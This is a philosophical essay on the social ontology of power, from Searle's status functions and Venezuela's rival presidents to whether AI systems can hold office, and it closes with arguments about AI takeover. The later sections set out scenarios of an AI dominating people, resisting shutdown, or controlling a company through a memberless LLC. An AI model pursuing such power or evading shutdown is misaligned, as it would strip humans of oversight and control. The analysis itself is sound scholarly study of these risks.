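### From a person to a president

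The same steps apply to a president. X is a person who has won the electoral vote and taken the oath, Y is the president, and C is again the United States. He can stop a bill from becoming law with a signature because legislators, judges and officials accept him as president, not because of any physical ability. Searle points out that the office brings duties as well as rights. For example, the president may veto legislation but must also report to Congress on the state of the union.

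People can accept a president without approving of him. In 2002, Searle observed that many Americans did not want George W. Bush as president, and some thought he had gained the office illegitimately, yet nearly all recognised his powers. Brian Donohue's *Social Ontology and Social Normativity* (2020) quotes a later passage in which Searle says that acceptance ranges from enthusiasm to "grudging acknowledgment", including that of people who feel helpless to change anything. Searle came to prefer the word "recognition" to "acceptance" to avoid misunderstanding.

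### How powers rest on other powers

Suppose a federal judge signs a warrant and the police search a house. Her signature authorizes the search because she is a judge. She is a judge because the president nominated her and the Senate confirmed her, and the Constitution gives them the power to appoint judges this way.

Molly Brigid Flynn (2012), in *A Realer Institutional Reality*, follows a similar chain to its end. Barack Obama could command the army because he was president. He was president because the electoral college had voted for him and he had taken the oath. These acts counted because of the Constitution, which conventions in the states had ratified between 1787 and 1790. The conventions' votes counted as ratification because of Article VII of the Constitution itself. The reasoning is circular, and only people's acceptance of the Constitution supports it.

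People don't have to accept every rule in such a chain. Donohue imagines a manager who decides that anyone more than ten minutes late for work will get a warning. The staff may think this is silly, but the rule still holds because company documents allow managers to make rules, and those documents depend on the law. A few widely accepted rules can therefore support thousands that hardly anyone has read. The powers that depend on those few rules can also disappear together. When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Mikhail Gorbachev lost every power of his office within days, although he had the same abilities as before.

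Flynn adds that people often want a better reason for an institution than "because we say so". The ancient Egyptians believed that the Pharaoh was descended from the sun god Re, and the American colonists appealed to truths they called self-evident. Such beliefs may be false even if everyone holds them, unlike the belief that a bill is money. If most people stopped believing in the Pharaoh's divine descent, they might keep obeying him for a while, but Flynn thinks his position would be precarious.

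### Why Searle thinks political power comes from below

Searle concludes that all political power is deontic power, since presidents, village councils and local party bosses all hold it through a status that others recognise. He says that people exercise political power from above, but it "comes from below", in dictatorships as much as in democracies. This resembles Sharp's view of obedience, except that Searle emphasises accepted rights and duties. If his department head asks him to join a committee, he has a reason to agree even if committees bore him and there is no penalty for refusing.

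This is a constitutive claim, but Searle also draws causal conclusions from it. He thinks communism in Europe and apartheid in South Africa collapsed mainly because large numbers of people withdrew their acceptance. He admits that individuals usually still feel powerless, which is why revolutionaries try to create a rival kind of collective intentionality, such as class consciousness or student solidarity.

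Searle thinks a government needs a monopoly, or nearly one, on armed violence, because some people will always break the rules. But he calls the slogan that power grows out of the barrel of a gun one of the dumbest in twentieth-century political philosophy. A lone man with a gun, he says, is likely to be among the least powerful people in his community. Guns become politically useful when an army, a police force or a revolutionary movement uses them, and its members must first accept one another's positions. Like Arendt's argument about violence, this argument assumes that weapons need people to use them.

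Unlike Arendt, Searle counts what force can do as power. He says an occupying army has brute physical power over the inhabitants but no political power unless they come to accept its right to give orders. The general alone in his bunker would likewise have power over the city but hold no office in it.

This line between political and brute power is hard to draw in a dictatorship. Searle says that Hitler and Stalin had to maintain acceptance through rewards, punishments and terror. But if a Muscovite obeyed Stalin only because he feared the camps, he obeyed for the same reason as people under foreign occupation. Searle could reply that the Muscovite still regarded Stalin as his country's leader, whereas people under occupation regard their governor as an invader. That difference may not change what anyone does, though. If people obey only out of fear, their acceptance of the ruler's status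 doesn't explain why he stays in power.

### Barnes on power as shared knowledge

The British sociologist Barry Barnes explained power through what people know about one another, whether or not they think anyone has a right to command. In *The Nature of Power* (1988), he describes a society as a distribution of knowledge. People know how others routinely behave and act accordingly, which lets them do far more together than they could separately. Barnes calls this added capacity social power, and thinks powerful people are those with discretion over its use.

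Suppose a fishing village has a volunteer lifeboat crew. When a woman called Nell rings the bell, twenty people run to the boat, because each knows that the others will come and that Nell decides when to launch. She has this power because everyone believes she does, and each launch gives them more evidence for the belief. If a false rumour spread that she had retired, nobody would come when she rang, and she would in effect have lost the power to decide when to launch.

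Barnes can explain some kinds of power that Searle's account of status functions leaves out. Prisoners may all know which inmate controls the telephone without thinking he has any right to. Barnes can also easily explain the hundred guards who obey a dictator they hate, since each guard needs only a belief about what the others will do. But his account is less helpful with the woman in the café. She can predict that nobody will find out if she takes the money, yet she still thinks it belongs to someone else.

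Barnes also describes authority, unusually, as power without discretion. A passport clerk can get border guards around the world to let people through, but has to approve everyone who meets the conditions. On this view, the clerk has authority, and whoever sets the conditions has power.

### Two presidents of Venezuela

In January 2019, two men claimed to be president of Venezuela. Nicolás Maduro had won a second term the previous May, after the authorities barred several of his leading rivals from running. The opposition-controlled National Assembly declared his presidency illegitimate and the office vacant. It argued that under the constitution its leader, Juan Guaidó, should take over until a new election, and on 23 January he took an oath before a crowd in Caracas. The United States recognised him that day, and more than fifty governments eventually did. Russia, China and Cuba still recognised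 Maduro, as did Venezuela's army commanders, supreme court and ministries.

Polls suggested that far more Venezuelans supported Guaidó than Maduro. But people who despised Maduro still had to ask his officials for a passport, because Guaidó couldn't print one. On 30 April, Guaidó appeared outside an air base in Caracas with a few dozen soldiers and called on the rest of the army to join him, but hardly anyone did.

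Guaidó's status did have effects abroad, however. His side appointed a new board for Citgo, the American refining business of Venezuela's state oil company. The United States accepted expired Venezuelan passports after the National Assembly extended their validity. Both sides claimed Venezuelan gold worth more than a billion dollars held at the Bank of England. In December 2021, Britain's Supreme Court ruled that British courts had to treat Guaidó as president because the British government had recognised him.

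Searle's formula can describe this situation because it includes a context. Guaidó counted as president in a London courtroom, and Maduro in a Venezuelan barracks. But we can't use the formula to determine who was entitled to the office. Flynn compares some declarations to those of a baseball umpire. The umpire's call makes a pitch a strike for the purposes of the game, but he is supposed to call only those pitches that really were strikes. Guaidó's supporters similarly claimed that he was already president under the constitution and that people should therefore accept him, not that their acceptance would make him president.

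Who actually had the powers of the office depends on whose acceptance counts. Donohue distinguishes the people who accept a rule from the people it applies to. A beginner at poker can hold a royal flush without having heard of one, because other people know the rules. Donohue also draws on the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, who thinks that ordinary citizens can be subject to a law they haven't accepted, as long as officials accept a plan to treat them as subject to it.

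Inside Venezuela, as Hume would have expected, the acceptance that mattered most was that of soldiers, judges and civil servants. Political power may come from below, but most of Maduro's came from people who worked for the state. Some of their support may not have been acceptance in Searle's sense, because senior officers held profitable positions that they stood to lose if Maduro fell. But a private who obeyed his colonel because of his rank was recognising a status, which is acceptance in Searle's sense.

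In December 2022, opposition legislators voted 72 to 29 to abolish Guaidó's interim presidency, and it ended without a fight. Maduro's office, by contrast, survived his removal. In January 2026, American forces captured him and took him to New York. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and the army and the ministries then took orders from her.

### Whether institutions need declarations

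Searle later made the stronger claim that people create and maintain every status function through declarations, which make something true by representing it as true. For example, a chairman ends a meeting by saying it is over. Searle says that declarations need not be explicit. If colleagues keep saying they can't decide anything until Sally arrives, they are treating her as the boss, even if nobody has ever called her that.

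Frank Hindriks's *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* (2013) argues that this exaggerates the role of language. In one of Searle's own examples, a wall crumbles until only a line of stones is left, but people go on treating the line as a boundary. They might never have talked about it, and might have learned not to cross it from one another's frowns. Searle allows that there may be no moment when anyone declares the stones to be a boundary, but he insists that people must somehow represent them as one. Hindriks thinks that if any shared belief counts as a linguistic representation, Searle's claim is trivial, but if people must use words or symbols, the stones seem to be a counterexample.

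Hindriks seems to be right about the stones. But Searle's claim is more plausible for complicated offices, because people could hardly learn from frowns alone that two-thirds of each house of Congress can override a president's veto.

### Whether recognition can create duties

Searle came to think that a community accepts an institution if each member recognises it and believes that the others do too. Hindriks objects that this isn't enough to create rights and duties. He argues, following Margaret Gilbert and Raimo Tuomela, that people also need a collective commitment. Gilbert's favourite example is of two people who agree to go for a walk together. If one strides off ahead, the other has a right to complain, because they committed themselves to walking as a pair. Two strangers who notice that they are walking side by side have no such right.

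This is convincing for walks but less so for states. Someone may never have agreed to her country's constitution, and may hate it, but still have a legal duty to pay tax. Donohue suggests a rule about duties holds in a group if its members tend to watch whether people follow it and to punish or blame those who don't. This explains how a tax evader can have a duty he never accepted. But a gang that demands protection money also watches shopkeepers and punishes those who don't pay, and it would be strange to say the shopkeepers owe it anything. Hindriks himself thinks real institutions probably rest on a mixture of stronger and weaker attitudes. For example, judges might be committed to a constitution that most citizens merely recognise.

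### Institutions as rules in equilibrium

Hindriks and the philosopher Francesco Guala proposed a different account in 2014. They argued that institutions are rules in equilibrium, meaning rules that nobody has a reason to break as long as everyone else follows them. In their example of property, two people follow the rule that whoever occupied a piece of land first uses it and the other stays away.

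Suppose, with invented figures, that the land is worth 2 to someone who uses it alone, that poorer land elsewhere is worth 1, and that two people each get 0 if they fight over the better land. The rule tells whoever arrived first to use the better land and the other to go elsewhere. The first gets 2 by following the rule and would get only 1 by leaving. The other gets 1 by following it and would get 0 by moving in. Neither gains by breaking the rule, so it can last without enforcement. Hindriks and Guala think a rule about what counts as property can be reduced to instructions of this kind.

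Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, replies that these instructions leave out what makes something property. An owner has a right to use her land, but nobody has instructed her to use it, and she may leave it empty. He also contrasts property and promises with driving on the right. Apart from the law, his only reason to drive on the right is that everyone else does, but he should keep his promises even if most people break theirs.

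In *Understanding institutions*, a reply to Searle and other critics, Hindriks and Guala (2015) maintain that simple rules about who came first differ only in degree from sophisticated institutions such as money. They add that an account of institutions should be compatible with different theories of how people override their selfish desires. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2015) points out in *On defining institutions* that defining institutions is a different task from analysing them, which may explain part of the disagreement.

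The idea of an equilibrium is probably more useful than Searle's formula for explaining why Maduro's officers stayed loyal. An officer who deserted alone risked prison, but many might have deserted if they had expected most of the others to. We still need Searle's concepts to describe what the officers were loyal to, because we can't explain what a commander-in-chief is without mentioning rights and duties.

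### Social facts that nobody has accepted

The American philosopher Amie Thomasson pointed out that some social facts exist without anyone having accepted them. An economy can be in recession for months before economists notice, and could be in one even if nobody had the concept of a recession. Searle replied that a recession is a consequence of institutional facts but is not itself an institutional fact, because it brings no rights or duties of its own.

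This reply protects his theory of institutions, but recessions also change how much power people have. During a recession, an employer's deontic powers over her staff, such as her legal rights, stay the same. But she may be able to demand longer hours, because they would struggle to find other jobs. By Emerson's reasoning, her power over them has grown because they depend on her more. Searle recognises that the rich have power over the poor because they can pay for what they want, but he classes this as economic power. However it is classed, the staff work the extra hours without having accepted any new status for their employer.

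## Whether an AI system can hold an office or other institutional power

A recession can give an employer more power over her staff without anyone granting her a new status, but nobody becomes a judge that way. An AI system could be a judge only if people accepted it as one. How much power it would then have depends on four questions:

- Can people give an AI system a status?
- Can the system use the powers that come with the status?
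- Does it have to recognise duties and answer for them?
- Can it take part in the acceptance that creates statuses?

Even a human being can hold an office without being able to exercise its powers. Alfonso XIII became king of Spain at birth in 1886, but his mother governed for him until he was sixteen.

### What Searle's view of computers rules out

Searle thought that computers have no intentionality of their own, meaning that nothing in a computer is about anything unless people interpret it that way. In his best-known argument, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters and passes back the shapes that the rulebook prescribes. His answers may be excellent, but he doesn't understand them or the questions. Searle thought a computer was in the same position, because it also handles symbols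 by their form. Many critics reply that the man is only part of a larger system, which might understand Chinese as a whole.

Even if Searle is right, people can give an AI system a status. He says people impose status functions on "objects or people", and a ten-dollar bill has one without understanding money. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person. Two people, one chosen by the government and one by Māori tribes, act on its behalf.

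Searle's view does bear on whether a system can use its powers. A president has to mean to veto a bill, so a parrot that says "I veto this" vetoes nothing. On Searle's view, a computer, like the parrot, means nothing by its output. But people can attach legal consequences to what a machine does without supposing that it means anything. When a traffic light turns red, drivers have a duty to stop. Similarly, a parliament could decide that a benefit claim counts as approved once a certain program marks it as approved. Claimants would then be paid, even though Searle would deny that the program had decided anything.

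Searle also thinks that recognising a duty can make a person want to carry it out, and that no other animal, as far as we know, can act on its duties. If computers have no thoughts of their own, they can't recognise duties either, although a program may do exactly what a duty requires. A computer could still hold an office, but on Searle's view someone else would always have to carry out the duties and answer for failures, as Alfonso's mother did for him.

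If Searle is right, computers also could not help to create statuses. A ticket machine takes a coin because the coin has the right size and weight, not because the machine regards it as money. On his account, computers could exchange tokens without creating money, unless people came to recognise the tokens as money.

### Companies

A company has no mind, but it can own land, sue its customers and owe taxes. It can do these things because humans act for it. Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a human being.

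Humans can also let a machine act for a company. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the reduction after his trip. He took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and in February 2024 ordered the airline to pay him.

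The airline had put the chatbot on its website, so it had to answer for what the chatbot told customers, and the tribunal didn't need to ask whether the chatbot understood what it said. An AI system can therefore help a company use its powers without having any legal powers itself. But companies are weak evidence that an AI system could hold power without people, because a company normally has directors or owners whom a court can order to act.

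### A company with nobody in it

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 and 2015 that American law may already allow a company without people. His proposal uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a form of business whose owners, called members, can largely write their own rules. It works like this:

1. A woman sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the company's private rulebook, under which the company must do whatever a certain AI system decides.
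3. She leaves the company and nobody replaces her.

If this works, the company can still own property and make contracts, but only the AI system decides what the company does. Although the system is not a legal person itself, it controls one that no human controls, which is almost as useful as being one.

One obstacle is that many states have adopted a model law that dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern replied that members can change most of the model law's rules in their operating agreement, and that this rule is not among the listed exceptions. A founder might also try to avoid the rule by setting up two companies that own each other, so that each always has a member.

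The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that judges wouldn't read the law this way, since legislators plainly hadn't meant to allow companies without people. Judges have some room to agree with him, because the model law defines an operating agreement as an agreement of all the members. A judge could say that a company with no members has no agreement for the AI system to rely on. The company would also have trouble with other institutions, such as American banks, which have to identify a human who controls a company before they open an account for it.

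In 2018, another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, thought Bayern's proposal would work and found this alarming. He warned that criminals could set up such companies and that the threat of prison would not deter the software. He doubted that states would prevent this, because they compete for the fees that companies pay to register.

Scherer probably has the stronger legal argument, but that may not matter much. Suppose the founder, instead of leaving, pays her cousin $500 a month to be the only member and sign whatever the AI system produces. The company then has a human member and can open a bank account, but the system makes the same decisions as before. The main difference is that a court can find the cousin, and he might refuse to sign.

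### State laws against AI personhood

At least three American states have passed laws against treating AI systems as legal persons. Idaho's law, in force since July 2022, denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded artificial intelligence from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Since May 2024, Utah has forbidden its government bodies to grant or recognise personhood for AI systems, plants, bodies of water, the weather and astronomical objects. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would deny AI systems personhood and also stop them from owning property, marrying or managing companies.

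Utah's list suggests that these laws are partly a response to campaigns for the rights of rivers and lakes. The laws also support the view that a mindless thing can have a legal status, since there would be little point in forbidding something impossible. A later legislature could repeal them.

The laws don't clearly prevent Bayern's arrangement, because the legal person in his proposal is the company. They do even less to address the case of the cousin. Legislators who want to stop an AI system from running a company have to regulate who makes the company's decisions, as Ohio's bill is meant to do, as well as who counts as a person.

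### Albania's "minister"

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become a minister and make public contracts free of corruption. Diella had begun that January as a chatbot on the government's website. The president's decree on Rama's own appointment, quoted by AI World, more modestly gives the prime minister "responsibilities for the establishment and functioning" of a virtual minister in its second article. When the president approved the cabinet three days later, Diella was not on the list of ministers, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Albania's constitution requires cabinet members to be human beings.

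Rama let the avatar address parliament in a prerecorded video during the debate on his new government. "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," it said. Opposition members walked out, and 39 of them later asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two decrees that mentioned Diella.

The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and a month later published its reasons, which Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) describes. The judges found that Diella is a computer platform with no legal personality, that it can't act independently and that nobody had appointed it to the cabinet. They said a technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace the powers the law gives to officials. They didn't decide whether the decrees were constitutional because, in their view, the disputed parts concerned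 only the prime minister and made no general rules, so the members of parliament couldn't challenge them in this way. Two judges disagreed and would have struck them down, as *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports.

The ruling also assigns legal responsibility, at least in general terms. Rama is responsible for setting up the system and for how it works. If an official uses it to award a contract, the official or public body with the legal power to award that contract remains responsible for the decision. But a losing bidder can't tell from this general principle whom to sue. *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (ABC Color, September 2026) reported that nobody had ever named a particular person who would answer for Diella's decisions.

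There may not have been any decisions to answer for. The head of Albania's procurement agency told journalists that month that the project was still in development and that its technical specifications were barely finished. Prosecutors had accused officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders in exchange for bribes, and the agency's director was under house arrest. ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used Diella in the alleged scheme.

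The chatbot still helps people get official documents. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes a video in which the avatar claimed to have helped issue more than 160,000 documents with an electronic seal. If the figure is right, this is a modest use of the state's powers. The seal counts because other offices accept it, which doesn't require anyone to think of the software as a minister.

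So Diella received a title but no power of its own. Likewise, Norway's royal guard promoted a penguin at Edinburgh Zoo to major general in 2023, but the rank gives it no authority over soldiers. In Diella's case, as in Venezuela, only acceptance by judges and officials counted. Ordinary people can be wrong about who holds an office. The actress whose face and voice the government used for Diella is suing over that use, and complains in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) that strangers now take her for a member of the government.

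An AI system could still become a minister in Albania if parliament amended the constitution and made the program's choice of supplier legally binding. The program would then hold a real office, whether or not it understood what a contract was.

### Officials who approve whatever a system recommends

However, a program could in practice make the decisions without Parliament amending the law, if officials simply approved whatever it recommended. The officials would still hold the power legally.

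Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused a woman will do so again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the program calculates a risk level that helps to determine how much protection the woman gets. Officers may overrule the rating. In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that they accepted it about 95 per cent of the time, the same figure that an audit by the Spanish group Eticas had given in 2022. The newspaper also reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed. The system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

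We can't infer from the 55 deaths, shocking as they are, how often the program is wrong, because it gives most women a low rating. Officers' 95 per cent rate of agreement with the program doesn't establish its power over them either. A doctor may agree with a laboratory's test results just as often because the tests are good. To measure the program's power, we would need to know what officers would have done if it had given the same woman a different rating. Suppose, with invented figures, that officers would send a patrol to her house 90 per cent of the time after a high rating and 15 per cent of the time after a low one. On Dahl's measure, the program's power over that decision would be 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. If officers mostly relied on their own judgement, the two percentages would be almost equal.

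Experiments suggest that officials don't defer to advice merely because it comes from a computer. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported on three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 people, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants received the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and were no more likely to follow it when it came from the algorithm. But the civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them more cautious. An experiment also can't easily reproduce the conditions of a busy office, where overruling the program takes extra time because the official has to explain why.

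The number of officials may matter more than their attitude to computers. If an official has 500 cases to approve in an eight-hour day, she has less than a minute for each. She can still legally reject any of them, and she could read one file carefully, but she can't read them all that way. If her department has also dismissed the people who used to do this work, the minister may need months of hiring and training before staff can take the decisions over again.

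VioGén is a fixed scoring formula with no goals of its own, so the people who chose its questions and weights probably have more of the power than it does. The same arrangement would be more worrying with a system that pursued goals, because the official's signature would make the system's choices legally binding even though no one had given it an office.

### If some AI systems were persons

A company can have institutional power without being a person in the moral sense. Some philosophers ask whether an AI system could one day be a person in that sense, with its own moral claims against others. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that it could, even if it felt nothing.

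Howells-Whitaker and Lazar start from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people count as full and equal members of society because they have two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, roughly the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worth doing in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They think that today's AI systems lack both powers and that future ones won't develop them by accident, but that engineers may soon be able to build systems that have them. Rawls had in mind powers that people exercise over a whole life, so such a system would have to last, and a copy that runs for a few minutes would probably not qualify.

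Searle would deny that a system without consciousness could have a sense of justice, because he thought that only a being capable of consciousness could have intentionality. If he was right, a system that felt nothing couldn't understand fairness. Its apparent sense of justice would be like the answers in his Chinese room thought experiment, which a man writes in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar want to avoid this dispute. They think Rawls's idea of a person shouldn't depend on a theory of consciousness, because he meant it to be acceptable to citizens who disagree about the mind and the soul.

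If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right about the moral powers, political philosophers have four options. They could add sentience to Rawls's definition, which would make it depend on the controversial theories he wanted to keep out. They could give up his definition, as Lazar once briefly proposed, but he and Howells-Whitaker now think this would abandon liberalism's way of living with deep disagreement just when we most need it. Philosophers could instead accept AI persons and give them the same rights as humans. Or they could accept them as persons but work out afresh what humans and AI systems would owe one another, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively prefer.

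They reject giving AI persons the same rights as humans because AI persons would differ from us in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to go on existing, and why they would cooperate. These differences could upset familiar institutions. Suppose a town has 10,000 human voters and gives every AI person a vote. Anyone who could afford to run 10,001 copies of one system on election day could choose the mayor. If a system borrowed money and then copied itself, the bank would need to know which copy owed the debt. American federal judges serve for life, which might be forever for an AI system.

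These problems suggest that "one person, one vote" relies on facts about human bodies that political philosophers have rarely had to mention, though they don't show that an AI system couldn't be a person. Personhood also wouldn't settle who may hold office. A foreign student in Paris is a person with many rights, but she can't become president of France. A country could likewise respect an AI person's claims and still reserve positions in its courts and ministries for humans.

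### Statuses that AI systems give one another

An AI system might have a status among other AI systems even if people had not accepted it in any role. In the naming-game experiments, populations of language models settled on a shared convention, but a convention about letters doesn't give anyone a right. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came closer to recognizing one, because the teammate who hesitated to restore B's missing file behaved as if B had a right that others had a duty to respect.

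Searle would say that this only looked like acceptance. On Barnes's account, it is enough that the agents learned what others would do and acted accordingly, so there is no obvious reason to deny that B had a small amount of social power. The better test is whether agents follow such rules when breaking them would be useful and nobody would notice. The attack gives little evidence about this because the teams existed for only a few days.

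A status that only AI systems recognised would at first mean nothing to anyone else. If they all agreed that one of them was president of France, the French police would ignore them. But recognition can spread when people need something from those who already accept the status. Suppose AI systems did most of the repair work in a town and accepted payment only in their own token. A baker who thought the tokens were nonsense would still need some when her oven broke, so she would start to accept them for bread, and her suppliers would then have a reason to accept them from her. People would soon recognise the token as money, which would make it money on Searle's account too.

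### Whether people could take an office back

If people can give an AI system an office by accepting it, they should be able to end the office by ceasing to accept it. Suppose a country makes an AI system its land registrar, so that whoever its records list as the owner of a piece of land owns it. If citizens, courts and banks all stopped treating the records as final, the system would no longer be the registrar, even if it went on updating them. The constitutive claim, that an office depends on this kind of acceptance, holds for AI systems as well as for kings.

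Ending the office in practice would be harder. If one family rejected the register, no bank would lend on their house. They would need many others to reject it at the same time, like the people in Granovetter's square. They would also need another way to establish who owned what, because landowners might prefer a registrar they distrusted to none.

An AI registrar's position may depend on acceptance by other AI systems rather than by humans. Hume's sultan could ignore most Egyptians but not his soldiers, the mamelukes. Similarly, if AI systems also ran the banks and advised the judges, the registrar might keep its position as long as those systems went on using its records. To remove it, humans would then have to withdraw their acceptance from several institutions at once, which would be much easier if the judges still read cases for themselves.

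People also need to know when to take an office back. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that parliaments can safely delegate power to bodies such as central banks because they can monitor these bodies, judge their work and end the arrangement. An AI system that understood its supervisors far better than they understood it would weaken all three checks. If the supervisors can't tell good decisions from bad ones, they don't know when to withdraw their support, and a legal right to dismiss the system does them little good. Rost's argument is about superintelligence, but keeping a land register doesn't require superintelligence, and people could check one entry in a hundred against the original deeds. A long-term economic plan is much harder to check because its results may not appear for twenty years.

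Rost adds that people must have a technical guarantee that they can shut such a system down, not just the legal authority to do so. Withdrawing acceptance removes rights and duties, but it doesn't change passwords or stop machines. A caretaker who has lost his job can still get into the building if he has kept the keys.

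## What the accounts imply for takeover by a single AI system

If power exists only between agents, or only in groups, people who fear a takeover by a single AI system may be mistaken about what power it could have. They imagine the system acting without anyone's help, much as a caretaker who has kept his keys can empty a building overnight, but on a much larger scale.

### The sceptical argument

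A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. Power exists only in relations between agents or in their joint action.
2. So no single agent can have overwhelming power by itself.
3. To take over, a single AI system would need overwhelming power by itself.
4. Therefore no single AI system can take over.

This is a reconstruction. No prominent writer seems to defend all four steps, though some defend similar arguments. On an online forum, Kuss discusses the suggestion that superhuman intelligence would not be enough for a takeover, because a system would also need ways to coordinate and influence people. The AI researcher Blake Richards and colleagues made a more developed argument in 2023, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out. They think a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, computer chips and data centres, so it would want to preserve humanity,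 much as we want to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, and people would have many chances to reconsider before building one.

The argument relies on the causal claim, and it is reasonable as long as AI systems need people. But an AI could need people and still control them, just as a farmer needs her cows but decides when to milk them.

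The castaway who can catch fish is a counterexample to the first premise, unless "power" just means power over someone. Even if we grant that premise, the second doesn't follow from it, because a relation can be completely one-sided. A debt requires both a lender and a borrower, but one moneylender may hold the debts of a whole village. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes power as relational and still concludes that AI might dominate all five kinds it distinguishes, which include economic power, physical power and power over what people know.

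If power belongs only to groups, as Arendt thought, the second premise follows but the third fails. A takeover deprives humanity of power, and Arendt held that violence can destroy power without creating any. Suppose an AI system with armed drones breaks up every parliament, army and public meeting until people can no longer act together. On her account, humanity has lost its power and the system has gained none, even though the system now decides what happens.

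Even if the argument worked, it would not cover groups of AI systems, and writers on takeover rarely limit their claims to a single system. The extreme case in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* is "an AI or set of AIs" that tries to take over the world.

### Harm without power

The drones illustrate the chief objection to the sceptic, which is that a system could do terrible harm without having power in any collective sense. Tarsney lists three reasons why a superhuman AI that succeeded in seeking power might be catastrophic. Humanity's loss of power might itself be a catastrophe. The AI might achieve goals that are disastrous for us, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or it might kill or enslave people so that they could never threaten it. None of this requires the AI to have partners, willing subjects or an office. If it fenced off the best farmland and shot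 anyone who climbed the fence, the people outside would starve even though the AI had only violence, in Arendt's sense, and not power.

Carlsmith thinks harm is easier to limit when AI systems don't seek power, because they have only the power they started with and won't fight people who try to stop them. But by power he means capacity, so his point doesn't reassure us about a system that gathers weapons, even if it has no followers.

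The sceptic's best reply is that destroying people is different from ruling them, and that the difference affects which scenarios are likely. An AI that wants to rule a country has to get millions of people to obey it every day, and on any day they might refuse, hide or get help from abroad. An AI that wants to kill everyone has to succeed only once, but it has to reach everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live far apart and in very different circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to explain why rescue, survival and adaptation would all fail. They treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes, and think that evidence for one doesn't automatically support another.

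The two dangers also call for different defences. A country that fears AI rule should protect its courts, trade unions and independent newspapers, whereas one that fears destruction should worry more about who controls weapons and whether some people could survive an attack.

The reply is right about this, but a takeover is still possible. The point may not even be reassuring, because if people are hard to rule, a system that needs nothing from them has another reason to get rid of them.

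### Bales on how AI could disempower humans

Bales also questions the step from powerful AI to powerless humans, but he doesn't deny that an AI could have power. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain a great deal of it and won't care about human flourishing. He then considers a simple argument:

1. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
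3. Therefore others, probably including humans, will lose power.

The first premise is plausible for power-over, at least when the power is illegitimate, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate, but it is false for power-to. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do many new things, but her patients can also do more than before. Instrumental convergence predicts only that AI systems will seek power-to. The word "power" therefore has two senses in the simple argument, and a better argument has to show how an AI's gain in power would cause humans to lose power.

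Bales distinguishes three forms this loss could take. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach's power over her players, by contrast, is legitimate because they agree to it and it helps them. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives, for instance because they can't get food and shelter or form friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

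One form can occur without the others. If AI factories accidentally poisoned a region's rivers, they could incapacitate the farmers there without giving them any orders. In another of Bales's cases, people keep control of most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humanity has then lost its influence over most of what happens, though many people might hardly notice.

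#### Gaining power over people

An AI might want power over people so that it could put them to work, or so that it could stop them from switching it off or building a rival. Bales thinks that if AI systems became as capable as he assumes, people would fairly clearly be dominated in one sense, because the systems could control them at will. This would be true even if the systems never used that control, just as a master dominates his servants even on days when he gives no orders. It is harder to say whether the systems would use it.

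Whether an AI system would have reason to control people depends largely on what Bales calls the scope of its goals. A system that has to advise a client within the next minute whether to buy a certain share has little reason to control anybody. A system that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, might try to get as much work out of people as it could, and might treat even slight interference as a threat. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have goals this broad.

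A system would also need abilities in an intermediate range, which he calls the "Goldilocks zone". A weaker system couldn't control people, and a stronger one would have little reason to, because it could do their work better itself and they couldn't threaten it. If AI improves gradually, it should pass through this range. But the range might not exist, because any system that could overpower humanity might already be too capable to need human labour or be threatened by human anger.

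Even in this range, an AI might do better to trade with people than to force them. War is expensive even for the winner, and countries often get what they want from one another more cheaply by buying it. If an AI attacked people, they would probably try to shut it down, with help from any other AI systems they still controlled or could persuade to join them.

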